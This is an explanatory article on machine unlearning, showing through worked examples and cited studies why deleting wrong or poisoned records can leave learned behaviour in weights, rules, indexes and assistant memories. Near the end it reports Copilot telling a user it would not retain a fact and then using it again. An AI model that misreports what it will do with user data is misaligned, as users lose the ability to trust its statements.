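# Removing Erroneous Data That a Machine Has Learned From: Why Deletion Can Leave Its Behaviour Unchanged

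## Stored records, learned behaviour and what deletion changes

Machine unlearning means changing a trained system so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. Operators use it when data turns out to be wrong or private, or when an attacker has planted *poisoned data*, training records altered on purpose to make a model misbehave. Deleting the data is often not enough, because learning from a record changes other parts of the system, and deleting the record does not undo those changes.

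In 2015 Cao and Yang named the process in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and described a case from their own laboratory. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the television show "Jeopardy!". News about the show began to appear on the colleague's phone, and continued after he deleted the search from his history. The service behind it, Google Now, chose items using preferences it inferred from search history, browsing history and other analytics, so a preference could remain after the search that produced it was deleted. Cao and Yang do not say in what form Google kept that preference, but the form determines what someone would have had to change to stop the news.

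The search entry was a *stored record*, an item of data that someone can look up and delete by itself, such as a database row, a document or a saved message. Suppose Google's software had used it to write "interested in quiz shows" into the man's profile. That line would be a *derived record*, a stored item that a system writes from other items. Summaries and extracted facts are also derived records, and a summary can remain after the message it came from is deleted. An erroneous derived record causes harm for as long as it exists, but whoever finds it can delete it. *Provenance*, a log of which records the system used to write each derived record, makes it much easier to find.

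The preference may also never have had its own entry. Many systems learn by adjusting *weights*, the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. Each weight usually carries the combined effect of many training records. Other systems learn by writing rules. A *learned mechanism* is anything produced by learning that computes behaviour without looking up the original records, such as weights or learned rules.

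Cao and Yang used the word "lineage" for both the records derived from data and the mechanisms learned from it, and observed that the deletion tools of their day did not remove this lineage. Google Search would delete a user's raw data on request, but not its lineage. Secure deletion, which stops anyone from recovering an erased file from a disk, also largely did not address what other programs had computed from the file.

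### A line fitted to four points

A model with a single weight can show the difficulty. A table lists four measurements (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 20). The first three lie on the line y = 2x. In the fourth, a reading of 8 was mistyped as 20.

A program fits a line y = w·x to the table, so the slope w is the model's only weight. The method of least squares picks the w that makes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − wx)², as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives Σx(y − wx) = 0, and therefore

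w = Σxy / Σx² = (2 + 8 + 18 + 80) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) = 108 / 30 = 3.6.

For x = 5 the program predicts 3.6 × 5 = 18.

Now someone finds the error and deletes the row (4, 20) from the table. The program still predicts 18 for x = 5, because it multiplies x by w and does not read the table. The deletion changes only the data that the next fit will use. The bad row also affects predictions away from x = 4. At x = 1 the program predicts 3.6, although the table still contains the correct value, 2.

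In unlearning, the bad row is the *forget set*, the training records whose effect should be removed. The other three rows are the *retain set*, the records that are kept. Refitting the line to those three rows gives a slope of 28 / 14 = 2 and a prediction of 10 at x = 5. The refitted line is the *retrained reference*, a model trained from the start on the retain set alone, and it is the standard for judging every other method.

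An operator might instead add a check that blocks any output above 15. This blocks the 18, but for x = 3 the program still outputs 10.8, where the reference gives 6, because the slope has not changed. The check is a *suppression*, a change that stops an output from appearing while what produced it stays in the system. *Removal* is a change after which the system no longer contains what produced the output. Refitting removes the error from the model, but if the bad row is still in the table, the next scheduled fit will bring the slope back to 3.6. Removal from the whole system therefore requires both deleting the row and refitting the model.

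*Model editing* has the narrower aim of changing one particular answer that a trained model gives. A line with one weight can't be edited this way, because any edit that changes the answer at x = 5 also changes every other answer except the one at x = 0. In a model with billions of weights, an edit can be far more local, but how much of the old answer survives elsewhere is then an open question. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association.

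### Subtracting a record's share

Refitting is not the only way to reach a slope of 2. The bad row added 4 × 20 = 80 to the upper sum and 4² = 16 to the lower one. If the program saved the two sums along with the slope, the operator can take the row's share out of each:

w = (108 − 80) / (30 − 16) = 28 / 14 = 2.

This result exactly matches the retrained reference, and computing it didn't require rereading the other three rows. With three million sound rows, the correction would still take only two subtractions and a division. An operator who knows the true reading can also add the corrected row (4, 8), which gives 60 / 30, again 2.

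The method needs both the saved sums and the values in the bad row. The slope alone is not enough, because countless different tables produce a slope of 3.6. Someone who erases the row before correcting the model loses the two numbers to subtract and has to refit the model.

Cao and Yang turned this arithmetic into a general approach. They write a learning algorithm as a function of a small, fixed number of sums, Gₖ = Σ gₖ(xᵢ, lᵢ), where xᵢ is a training sample, lᵢ is its label and gₖ is an easily computed function of the two. To forget a sample p, the system replaces each Gₖ with Gₖ − gₖ(xₚ, lₚ) and computes the model again from the new sums. For the fitted line the two quantities are xy and x². Linear regression has this form, and so does naive Bayes, a classifier built on counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. Cao and Yang acknowledge that other researchers had already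 published incremental versions of several algorithms. Their own contribution was a single method for any algorithm that can be rewritten as sums.

They tested unlearning on Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that learns in two stages. Zozzle first scores every candidate feature using four counts (malicious samples with the feature and without it, benign samples with it and without it) and keeps the top scorers. It then trains a naive Bayes classifier on those features. A bad sample therefore affects both the choice of features and the classifier's probabilities, and the unlearning procedure has to correct both. If it corrected only the probabilities, the detector would still use features that the bad sample had helped to select. The full procedure took 987 milliseconds, while retraining took a day and two hours.

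Removing a record is harder when an algorithm learns in repeated passes. Each pass computes its sums from the result of the previous one, so taking out one record changes an early pass and, through it, all the later ones. This happens in gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, because a record's contribution at a given step depends on the current weights, which the same record has already helped to shift. Cao and Yang subtract the record's share from the final state and then resume the passes until the model settles again. In PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 passes on average, compared with 42 for retraining.

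If the algorithm can settle in only one state, the resumed model must equal a retrained one. If it can settle in several, as k-means clustering can, the resumed model matches one that retraining might have produced, provided the algorithm could have chosen the resumed state as a starting point. Otherwise, some influence of the deleted data may remain. Cao and Yang expected such cases to be rare, but they tested only four systems, none of them a neural network, and the PJScan dataset had just 65 files. Their experiments are therefore little evidence of how well resuming would work on a large language model.

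They measured success as *completeness*, the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction. Three of the four systems reached 100 per cent, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks that relied on older techniques, reached 99.4. The result depends on which inputs are tested. At x = 0, a slope of 3.6 and a slope of 2 both predict 0, so a test on that input alone would pass the uncorrected line. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning more strictly. Because training often involves chance, retraining on the same records can produce different weights each time. Their definition therefore requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, which agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish.

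### When the records compute the answer

Some learners have no fitted weight to correct. A nearest-neighbour rule keeps the whole table and answers each query with the y of the row whose x is closest. Given the same four rows and the query x = 5, it finds (4, 20) and answers 20, which is further off than the fitted line's 18. Deleting that row makes (3, 6) the closest, so the next answer is 6, without any refitting.

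| Query | Fitted line, before and after the row's deletion | Fitted line, after refitting | Nearest neighbour, before deletion | Nearest neighbour, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 3 | 10.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x = 5 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 6 |

*Making AI Forget You* (2019), a paper on learning algorithms designed for efficient deletion, calls such methods lazy because they put off their computation until a query arrives, which makes deletion trivial. The bad row also affects only the answers to queries closer to 4 than to 3, whereas it tilts the whole fitted line.

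The answer of 6 is still poor if the true relation is y = 2x. However, a nearest-neighbour rule would have given exactly this answer if the bad row had never existed, so the removal is complete. Completeness in Cao and Yang's sense also compares the unlearned system with a retrained one, and the two count as agreeing when they give the same wrong answer.

Current systems often combine the two designs. A language model computes with weights, and the software around it may also fetch documents or saved notes and add them to the model's input. The same false statement can then be in both a document, where deletion works as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule, and the weights, where it works as it does for the slope. Xu and colleagues conclude that deleting a source record, or clearing an item from an index, cache or memory, does not establish that its influence has gone from whatever depended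 on it.

### Compiled rules in Soar

Researchers met the same difficulty in programs that learn rules, long before anyone spoke of unlearning. Development of Soar, a software architecture for building general problem-solving agents, began in the early 1980s. Its current version keeps if-then rules in a long-term procedural memory and facts in a separate long-term semantic memory.

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains how Soar learns new rules. When the existing rules cannot settle what to do next, Soar declares an impasse and opens a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the agent can recall facts, simulate actions or reason step by step. When this produces a result, a mechanism called *chunking* traces back through the reasoning to find the features of the original situation that the result depended on. It then writes a new rule, a *chunk*, with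 those features as its conditions and the result as its action. The next time the features occur, the chunk fires in a single step and no impasse arises. Chunking is off by default in current versions, but an agent's designer can choose to turn it on.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The semantic memory of a warehouse robot contains a false fact, that green crates hold glass. The robot has to move a green crate and could carry it fast or slowly, and none of its rules favours either. An impasse follows. In the substate the agent recalls the fact, applies a rule that glass breaks when carried fast, and returns a preference for going slowly. Chunking then writes:

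*If the task is to move a crate, and the crate is green, then prefer to carry it slowly.*

An engineer later corrects the stored fact to show that green crates hold towels. The robot still carries them slowly, because the chunk's only conditions are the task and the colour, and neither has changed. The chunk settles the choice at once, so no impasse arises, no substate opens, and the robot never looks up the corrected fact.

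Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the manual, explains why the glass is missing from the conditions. Chunking keeps as conditions only what belonged to the state above the substate. A fact that the agent recalls directly into the substate counts as local, so the chunk does not require it. The manual lists this as a source of over-general rules and also warns that semantic knowledge can change after the agent has learned from it. A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent retrieve the fact in the higher state. The chunk then has a third condition, that the statement about glass is in working memory, and it stops firing once the agent retrieves the corrected version instead. Some designers, though, want rules that do not depend on the recalled fact, because an agent that learns a task from instructions would gain little from a rule that fired only while the instructions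 were in its working memory.

Soar withdraws some conclusions automatically. In Laird's example, a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when the path is clear. As soon as an obstacle comes within range, the rule no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal, because the proposal remains tied to the conditions that produced it. A chunk like the one in the crate example is not tied to the recalled fact in this way.

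### Correcting the decision and keeping the rule

Incorrect knowledge was hard to repair in the Soar of 1988. According to an abstract for a seminar by John Laird, printed in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #4* (1988), Soar learned only by chunking, it added rules to its long-term memory but never modified, replaced or forgot them, and neither its learning mechanism nor its problem solver could examine existing rules. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) works within these limits by correcting decisions instead of long-term knowledge. It demonstrates the method on knowledge about which action to choose and presents extensions to other kinds of knowledge.

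Laird, Yager and colleagues, in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, then applied it to a robot arm that lined up blocks under an overhead camera. The program had learned from working with cubes a rule that ranked "approach" as the best action whenever the empty gripper was above a block it had to move. The researchers then gave it a triangular prism, which the gripper can lift only by its vertical faces. The gripper closed on the sloping sides and failed to lift the prism. With only its existing rules, the arm would have repeated the attempt indefinitely.

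The recovery procedure first reopens every decision by adding a dummy action ranked both better and worse than the others, which forces an impasse. In the substate that follows, a human adviser points out the feature that matters, here the angle between the gripper and a line that the camera sees along the top of the prism. The adviser marks "approach" as a failure in that situation and "rotate" as a success. Chunking compiles the outcome into a new rule that rotating is better than approaching when both actions are available and the gripper is above a block but not aligned with that line. From then on, the arm turned its gripper before going down on a prism.

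The old rule was still in memory and still ranked "approach" as best. The new rule wins because, in the procedure that the current Soar manual describes, Soar drops any action ranked worse than another before it applies "best" rankings.

This is suppression, and it is a reasonable choice for the robot arm because the old rule was right about cubes, and deleting it would have removed something the arm did well. However, the correction applies only when all the conditions of the new rule are met. If the camera missed the line on the prism, the arm would follow the old ranking and close its gripper on the sloping sides as before.

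An engineer working with Soar today can also remove the rule with the "excise" command, which deletes a rule by name or all learned rules together (*cmd production*, Soar command reference). In the warehouse, the engineer would also have to correct the false fact in semantic memory. Otherwise the next green crate would cause an impasse, the agent would reason from the glass again, and chunking would write the same rule a second time. Chunks can also arise from reasoning that used earlier chunks, so a rule built using the bad one would remain after the bad one was deleted. Soar's "explain" command shows which rule firings led to a given chunk, but only if it was recording that chunk's formation.

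### The order of work

Removal starts with finding where the behaviour is held, because each removal procedure reaches only certain places. A quick check is to delete the record and repeat the query. If the answer changes straight away, as with the nearest-neighbour rule, the system was computing it from that record. If the answer stays the same, the operator has to look for copies, derived records and learned mechanisms, and may find more than one of these. Xu and colleagues divide the job into seven stages (request, scope, localize, execute, propagate, verify, maintain) and also put locating the target before any intervention.

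The next step is to choose a procedure that reaches the place where the error is held. Deletion is enough for a stored or derived record. Correcting a compiled rule requires removing it and also fixing whatever the agent would use to work out the answer again. A weight needs refitting, subtraction or some further adjustment. All of these procedures also depend on the *discovery rate*, the share of erroneous records identified when removal begins, because even perfect retraining keeps the effect of a bad record that nobody has noticed.

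The operator then tests the behaviour itself, using other queries as well as the one that first exposed the error. For the fitted line, the operator requests predictions at x = 3 as well as x = 5, compares both with the retrained reference, and repeats the test after the program's next scheduled fit.

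## Finding where the behaviour is held

To find the source of a wrong answer, an operator can remove one suspect part at a time, leave everything else unchanged, and see when the wrong answer stops. If the suspect part is a record, the operator can delete it from a copy of the database or hide it from the lookup software, and keep the original until the repair is complete. The operator may still need the record's values to subtract its effect, and its wording helps in searching for other records that repeat the error.

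### An audit in three conditions

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, applied this method to a language model that looks facts up in a database. A *retrieval* step searches the database for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Geri Halliwell, Famous For, Spice Girls". For every fact they gave the same model the same prompt under three conditions:

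1. **Record present.** The database is complete and retrieval is on. This gives the baseline.
2. **Record deleted, retrieval on.** They delete the entry and every entry that states the same fact under other names, then check that no equivalent remains. If the answer persists, it comes from some other entry or from the weights.
3. **Record deleted, retrieval off.** The model receives only the prompt, so only the weights can supply the answer.

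Raeesi and Roed deleted true facts and counted how often the model still gave the deleted object. Someone looking for an error counts how often the model repeats the wrong value, and the arithmetic is the same. For a fact f with object o, let Y_on(f) be the answer after deletion with retrieval on, and Y_off(f) the answer after deletion with retrieval off. The two measures are

L(f) = 1 if Y_off(f) = o, and 0 otherwise;

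R(f) = 1 if Y_on(f) = o and Y_off(f) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

L is *parametric leakage* ("parameters" means weights). Its average over all facts is the share of deleted answers that the weights can produce alone. R is *retrieval-mediated correctness*, and its average is the share that the model gives only with retrieval.

They also log the entries that retrieval returns for each query. If the model gives the deleted answer although no returned entry states the deleted fact, they count that answer as a *retrieval artifact*. They prove that when L(f) is 0 and the deletion was complete, the artifact count for that fact must equal R(f). Agreement between the two confirms that the deletion removed every restatement of the fact. The size of R, not this agreement, shows how many answers survive.

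### Results of the audit

Raeesi and Roed used the database released with the model and twelve small ones they built, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. The Base version has one plain entry per fact, and the Alias version states the facts only under alternative names. The Noise version adds entries that lead to the same object by another route, and the Collision version adds entries with the same subject but a different object. Using six prompt styles, from direct questions to sentences for the model to complete, they made 12,228 deletions and collected 36,684 answers.

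With retrieval off, the model returned the deleted answer in 0.11 per cent of cases, or about 14 times. With retrieval on, it did so in 0.7 per cent of cases for the released database, 3.7 for Base, 6.2 for Alias, 7.2 for Collision and 13.6 for Noise. Nearly all of these answers came from neighbouring entries. In one case, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. Retrieval then found an entry giving the same city as the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States", and the model answered as before.

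After the same deletion in a Collision database, retrieval returned the entry for the country's largest city, and the model named New York City as the capital. An operator who checks only whether the old answer is gone would pass this result, even though the new answer is also wrong. The test should compare each new answer with the correct answer as well as with the deleted value.

The averages understate how much can survive deletion because they include three databases where the model scored about 0 to 1 per cent even with the record present, so there was almost nothing to remove. These three, which include the Noise database for politicians, account for 2,880 of the 12,228 tests. In the other two Noise databases, the model rebuilt the answer in 418 of 2,040 tests, about 20 per cent. For countries alone, the rate was between 23 and 46 per cent, depending on the prompt style.

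One setting probably raised these figures. The software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, so the model always received an entry after a deletion. Raeesi and Roed did not test other settings, and they used only one small model, with 382 million weights.

### Why ordinary models leak more

The 0.11 per cent comes from a favourable case. A *limited memory language model* is one whose training is designed to keep facts in a database and out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes the original design, trained from scratch on text containing lookup calls to a database of 54.6 million facts. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, set out the training rule for a later version. A language model normally learns by predicting every token (a word or part of a word) of its training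 text. Their model instead minimises

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t that is not in M,

where M is the set of positions inside marked facts. If the text says that someone was born in 1815 and "1815" is a marked fact, training does not penalise the model for failing to predict "1815". It does penalise the model for failing to start a lookup at that point. (A second part of the objective trains the lookup itself.) An ordinary model with retrieval has no such rule, and as Feldman and colleagues point out, it keeps factual knowledge in its weights.

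*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions trained on anonymised text so that they would not memorise facts. Without any supporting text, the ordinary models answered 12.5 to 40.3 per cent of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, while those trained on anonymised text answered 0.7 to 3.9 per cent. Recall also depends on which facts are tested. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), five ordinary models working without retrieval scored between 73.0 and 92.8 per cent on the CounterFact collection of facts and around 35 per cent on KILT-NQ, another collection.

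Retrieval can also hide what an ordinary model's weights contain. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a model that answered 83.7 per cent of questions correctly with no retrieved text. When the researchers gave it three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 attempts. The run without passages needed a different instruction, so the passages alone may not explain the whole difference. Even so, if an operator deleted a record from such a system and tested it only with retrieval on, a wrong answer could disappear from the output but remain in the weights. The instruction would only suppress the answer, which could return in any application that used the same model without that instruction.

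An early experiment shows why the retrieval-off condition is necessary. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) tested a model on questions about world leaders using copies of Wikipedia from two different years. The model answered correctly about the leaders of 2016 70 per cent of the time with the 2016 copy and 12 per cent with the 2018 copy, so replacing the database changed most of the answers. The answers that were still correct with the 2018 copy could have come from the weights or from passages in that copy that mention former leaders, and nobody can tell which without a retrieval-off test.

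The retrieval-off test needs its own prompt. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model given its usual prompt but no retrieved text tended to decline to answer, which understated what it could recall, so the researchers added a prompt telling it to answer from its own knowledge. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which also tells the model not to assume any external documents. Changing the prompt slightly weakens the comparison with the other conditions, but a refusal would provide no evidence about what the weights hold.

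### A worked example

Suppose staff have found 200 wrong facts, such as incorrect warranty periods, in the product database of a company's support assistant. The operator writes one question about each fact and runs the three conditions on a copy of the system.

| Condition | Wrong facts repeated, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Record present | 140 |
| Record deleted, retrieval on | 60 |
| Record deleted, retrieval off | 15 |

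Assume for now that the 60 are all among the 140, and the 15 all among the 60. Then 140 − 60 = 80 wrong answers depended on the record, 60 − 15 = 45 depended on other entries, and the weights alone could produce the other 15. The leakage rate is 15/200 = 7.5 per cent, and the retrieval-mediated rate is 45/200 = 22.5 per cent. Permanently deleting the 200 records would stop 80 of the 140 wrong answers, a little over half.

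The assumption may not hold. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that on average 6.7 per cent of the answers that models gave correctly without retrieval became wrong with it. In the same way, retrieval may mask a wrong answer that the weights can produce. Suppose 5 of the 15 appear only with retrieval off. Then only 10 of the 60 are answers the weights could give alone, and 50 depend on other entries. Subtracting the totals would give 45 instead of 50. Raeesi and Roed state the general relation, which here is 60 = 15 + 50 − 5. The operator should therefore record the results fact by fact, because the totals don't show the overlap.

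The 15 answers show that the weights alone can produce the error. Correcting them may not remove it, because retrieval may supply the same wrong warranty period from another entry. The log of returned entries gives early warning of this, and repeating the audit after each repair tests for it.

For sixty facts, the model never gave the wrong answer in the baseline. The question may not have brought up the record, so the operator should try other wordings before treating these facts as harmless. In Raeesi and Roed's tests, the prompt style strongly affected how well the model answered when the record was present.

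For the 45 answers that depended on other entries, the operator has to identify those entries. Some may be separate, undiscovered mistakes, and others may be derived records. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows that a model can recover information from a derived record after the source record is deleted. A deletion that followed the provenance log removed the derived record too. Traces of a deleted entry may also remain in the index that speeds up searches. In the retrieval system described in *Lightfoot* (2026), which is built on a graph of linked entries, exact deletion requires clearing the deleted document's traces from every derived structure, including each entry's list of neighbours.

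### Agents with saved notes

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, and it may save notes for later tasks. For an agent, the comparison is between a run with the notes and a run without them. Agents often act differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, so a single pair of runs can mislead. *ConMem* (2026) addresses this by judging separately whether the answer became better or worse and whether the agent's use of the notes changed the answer.

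*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines cases in which an agent completed a task three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. A reviewer looks for a note that the agent cited in its reasoning, or one whose steps the agent followed where the run without memory did something else. If no note explains the failure, the reviewer classes it as unrelated to memory. Some answers that match a wrong value may also be guesses, and estimating how many requires a comparison with an agent that never encountered the error.

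In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent had a note that linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. On a new problem that mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, it answered 122, even though it had also worked out that the correct answer was 61. Since the model could compute the right answer, the note was the cause of the error, and retraining the model would have been the wrong repair.

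### When an outside tool restores the answer

The error can also return from outside the system. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to make a model forget facts from the Harry Potter books, then gave it tools such as web search. Unlearning lowered the model's score on MUSE Books, a test of how much a model recalls from those books, from 37.9 to 9.7. With tools, the score rose to 29.8, regaining about 70 per cent of what it had lost. The original model scored 43.3 with the same tools.

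On a second test, about famous people, unlearning lowered the model's score without tools from 57.7 to 44.6, but giving the unlearned model tools raised it to 68.6. Unlearning also generally made the agents more likely to call a tool when asked about the unlearned material. Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to seek out or repeat that material. This reduced the MUSE Books score with tools to 15.8, still above the unlearned model's 9.7 without tools.

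The facts in these tests were true, so a web search could easily find them. A wrong fact returns in this way only if the outside source repeats it, which is likely if the error came from that source. If the source is correct, the tool may hide the problem, because the agent will look up the right answer while the wrong one remains in its weights. The operator should therefore run the audit both with and without tools.

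In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find where a behaviour is held, by testing the model alone, with saved memory, with a search tool, and with both. The search tool uses a fixed offline copy of web pages, so testers can't mistake a change in live search results for an effect of the repair. Each fact carries a provenance reference, so testers can trace an answer to a memory or a page. Where an operator cannot inspect an outside service, Lin, Xu and colleagues recommend recording that route as untested.

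### Switching off parts of the network

If the audit points to the weights, the operator may want to know which ones are responsible. A common approach is *ablation*, which means switching off one component of the network and measuring the effect on the answer. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the last step uses that total to compute a score for every possible next token. If ablating a layer barely lowers the wrong answer's score, this suggests that the layer contributed little to that answer.

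McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They ablated layers one at a time in a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer (one that carries information between positions in the text), later layers changed their output and partly made up for the loss. For layers in the middle of the network, this restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so a layer that had added 10 points would appear to have added only 3.

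*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the score of the correct token rose after the ablation. An operator therefore cannot correct for compensation by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

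Later work suggests that much of this compensation is already present before anyone switches anything off. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the layer just before them has added, even in normal operation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. They weakened the signal of the main component in steps and found that the contribution E of most later components changed along a straight line:

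E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the component's true-or-false signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is fixed for each later component, and "own" is the part of its contribution that does not depend on the signal. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in normal operation, which works against the answer. Without the signal, it contributes +1. This looks like compensation for the missing signal, but the component follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

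Ahmad and colleagues also show that the usual ways of switching off a component, such as setting its output to zero or to an average, correspond to different values of λ for different prompts, so two ablations of the same component can give different results. Their main experiments cover a single task, and other evidence suggests the explanation is incomplete. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the contribution of backup heads grew as researchers removed ten other heads one by one. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this growth.

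A component can therefore be involved in a behaviour even if ablating it has little effect. Even a large effect may not identify the right place to edit, since research on model editing has found that locating a fact does not show where to change it. For now, it is safer to treat the weights as a single location and, where possible, to trace the behaviour to the training records it came from.

### From audit result to procedure

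A single wrong fact can match more than one row of this table, in which case it needs each of the procedures listed.

| Audit result | Where the error is | Procedure that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer stops when the operator hides the record | The record | Delete or correct the record |
| It continues with retrieval on, stops with retrieval off, and the log shows another entry with the wrong value | Another wrong record or a derived record | Delete that entry and use provenance to find related ones |
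| It continues with retrieval on and stops with retrieval off, but no entry in the log contains the wrong value | Several entries in combination, or traces in the index | Correct the entries that combine to give the answer; clear or rebuild the index |
| A different wrong answer appears after the deletion | A neighbouring entry that does not answer the question | Add a correct record, or let the lookup return nothing |
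| The wrong answer continues with retrieval, memory and tools all off | The weights | Retrain, adjust or edit the model |
| It appears only with retrieval off | The weights, with retrieval masking the error | Retrain, adjust or edit the model; the masking is only suppression |
| It appears only with tools on | An outside source | Correct the source if possible; otherwise restrict the tool or train the model not to repeat the answer, both of which are suppression |
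| It never appears, even with the record present | Unknown | Repeat the audit with other wordings before choosing a procedure |

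## Deleting a record from an external memory, with what was derived from it

When an audit traces a wrong answer to a derived record, the operator needs to know what else the system wrote from the same error. An assistant with a long-term memory may have written many such records, because the language model writes much of that memory itself.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe how such a memory grows, using mem0, an open-source memory program, as an example. When new messages arrive, the program searches the memory for related entries. It puts these entries, the new messages and a few recent messages into the model's *context*, the text the model reads before it writes. The model then writes new memories, such as facts extracted from the messages, updates to older facts or a summary of the session. The program stores these and may retrieve them next time,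 so the model can write new memories based on earlier ones. In one experiment, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation (a turn is one person's message).

In their survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between original interactions, facts extracted from them, and abstractions such as a general profile of the user. They point out that an error can pass from the interactions into the abstractions.

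### One wrong fact in a growing memory

Suppose a purchasing manager confuses Harlow Paper with another supplier and tells her assistant on Monday that Harlow does not deliver on Fridays. A week later, the assistant's memory contains four items that reflect the mistake.

| Stored item | What the assistant wrote it from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's message | Nothing (the manager wrote it) | Harlow Paper doesn't deliver on Fridays |
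| Extracted fact | The message | Harlow Paper: no Friday deliveries |
| Summary of Monday | All of Monday's messages | Harlow doesn't deliver on Fridays; the budget meeting is now at 3 p.m. |
| Ordering note | The summary, and a later message that delivery takes two days | To have paper before the weekend, order by Tuesday |

The manager notices her mistake and deletes the message. The other three items remain, and when she asks which day to order paper, the assistant still answers Tuesday instead of the correct day, Wednesday.

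A search for "Friday" would find the extracted fact and the summary, but not the ordering note, which does not mention Fridays or Harlow. Deleting the whole summary would also lose the correct time of the budget meeting. The operator therefore needs a way to find everything derived from the message and restore the parts that were right.

Telling the assistant that Harlow does deliver on Fridays may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between a fact that has changed, a statement that was always wrong, and two statements that are each true in a different situation. They warn against handling all three by letting the newest statement override older ones. If the software treats the manager's correction as a change, it may keep the old statement as a true description of last week. It may also leave the ordering note as it is, because the new statement doesn't mention it.

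### Which records depend on the error

Ohrimenko gives a rule for finding the affected records. In Ohrimenko (2026), *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a message depends on everything that was in the context when the model wrote it, and on everything that those messages depended on in turn. If context(m′) is the set of messages in the context of m′, the set to delete along with a message m is

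Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every m′ such that m is in context(m′).

She illustrates the rule with a conversation of eight messages, in which the user writes the odd-numbered ones and the model the even-numbered ones. In message 1 the user says that they live in Paris, and in message 2 the model acknowledges it. Messages 4 and 8 contain information from which a reader could work out the city. The model's replies had these contexts:

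context(2) = {1}, context(4) = {1, 3}, context(6) = {5}, context(8) = {1, 7}.

Message 1 was in the model's context when it wrote messages 2, 4 and 8, and the model used none of those three to write anything else, so Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. Deleting only the messages that match "I live in Paris" would remove 1 and 2 but leave 4 and 8, from which the city can still be deduced.

Message 6 can be kept only because the software left message 1 out of its context. If the model had read the whole conversation before each reply, message 6 would also depend on message 1. Many chat programs always include at least the latest exchange in the context, so every reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message means deleting all that follow.

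A short context doesn't solve the problem either. Ohrimenko repeated the conversation with a model that could read only the last five messages. When the model wrote message 8, it could no longer read message 1, but it could read message 4, which it had written while message 1 was still in view. The location reached message 8 through message 4.

The rule can delete too much, because a message in the context may have had no influence on the reply. Ohrimenko suggests that some applications could delete only direct dependents, or estimate which messages influenced a reply most. The rule can also miss related messages. If the user later writes that they usually run beside the Seine, no log records a link between that sentence and message 1, because the user made the connection mentally. The operator has to search for such messages.

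### Deletion controls in commercial assistants

In August 2026 Ohrimenko tried the deletion controls of three commercial assistants. She reports only one example from each, so her results show that deletion can fail but not how often it does.

ChatGPT let users delete a whole conversation or an entry in its memory summaries, but not a single message. In one example, a user shared a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft 365 Copilot let users remove individual facts from a list of "Saved memories". In another example, a user removed a fact from this list and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but then used the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

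Gemini let users delete individual prompts. In one test, a user told it that they lived in Paris, then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the statement and the river question, along with Gemini's replies to them, which removed every mention of the city's name. The remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph naming a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. The test took place outside France, so the user's real location does not explain the answer.

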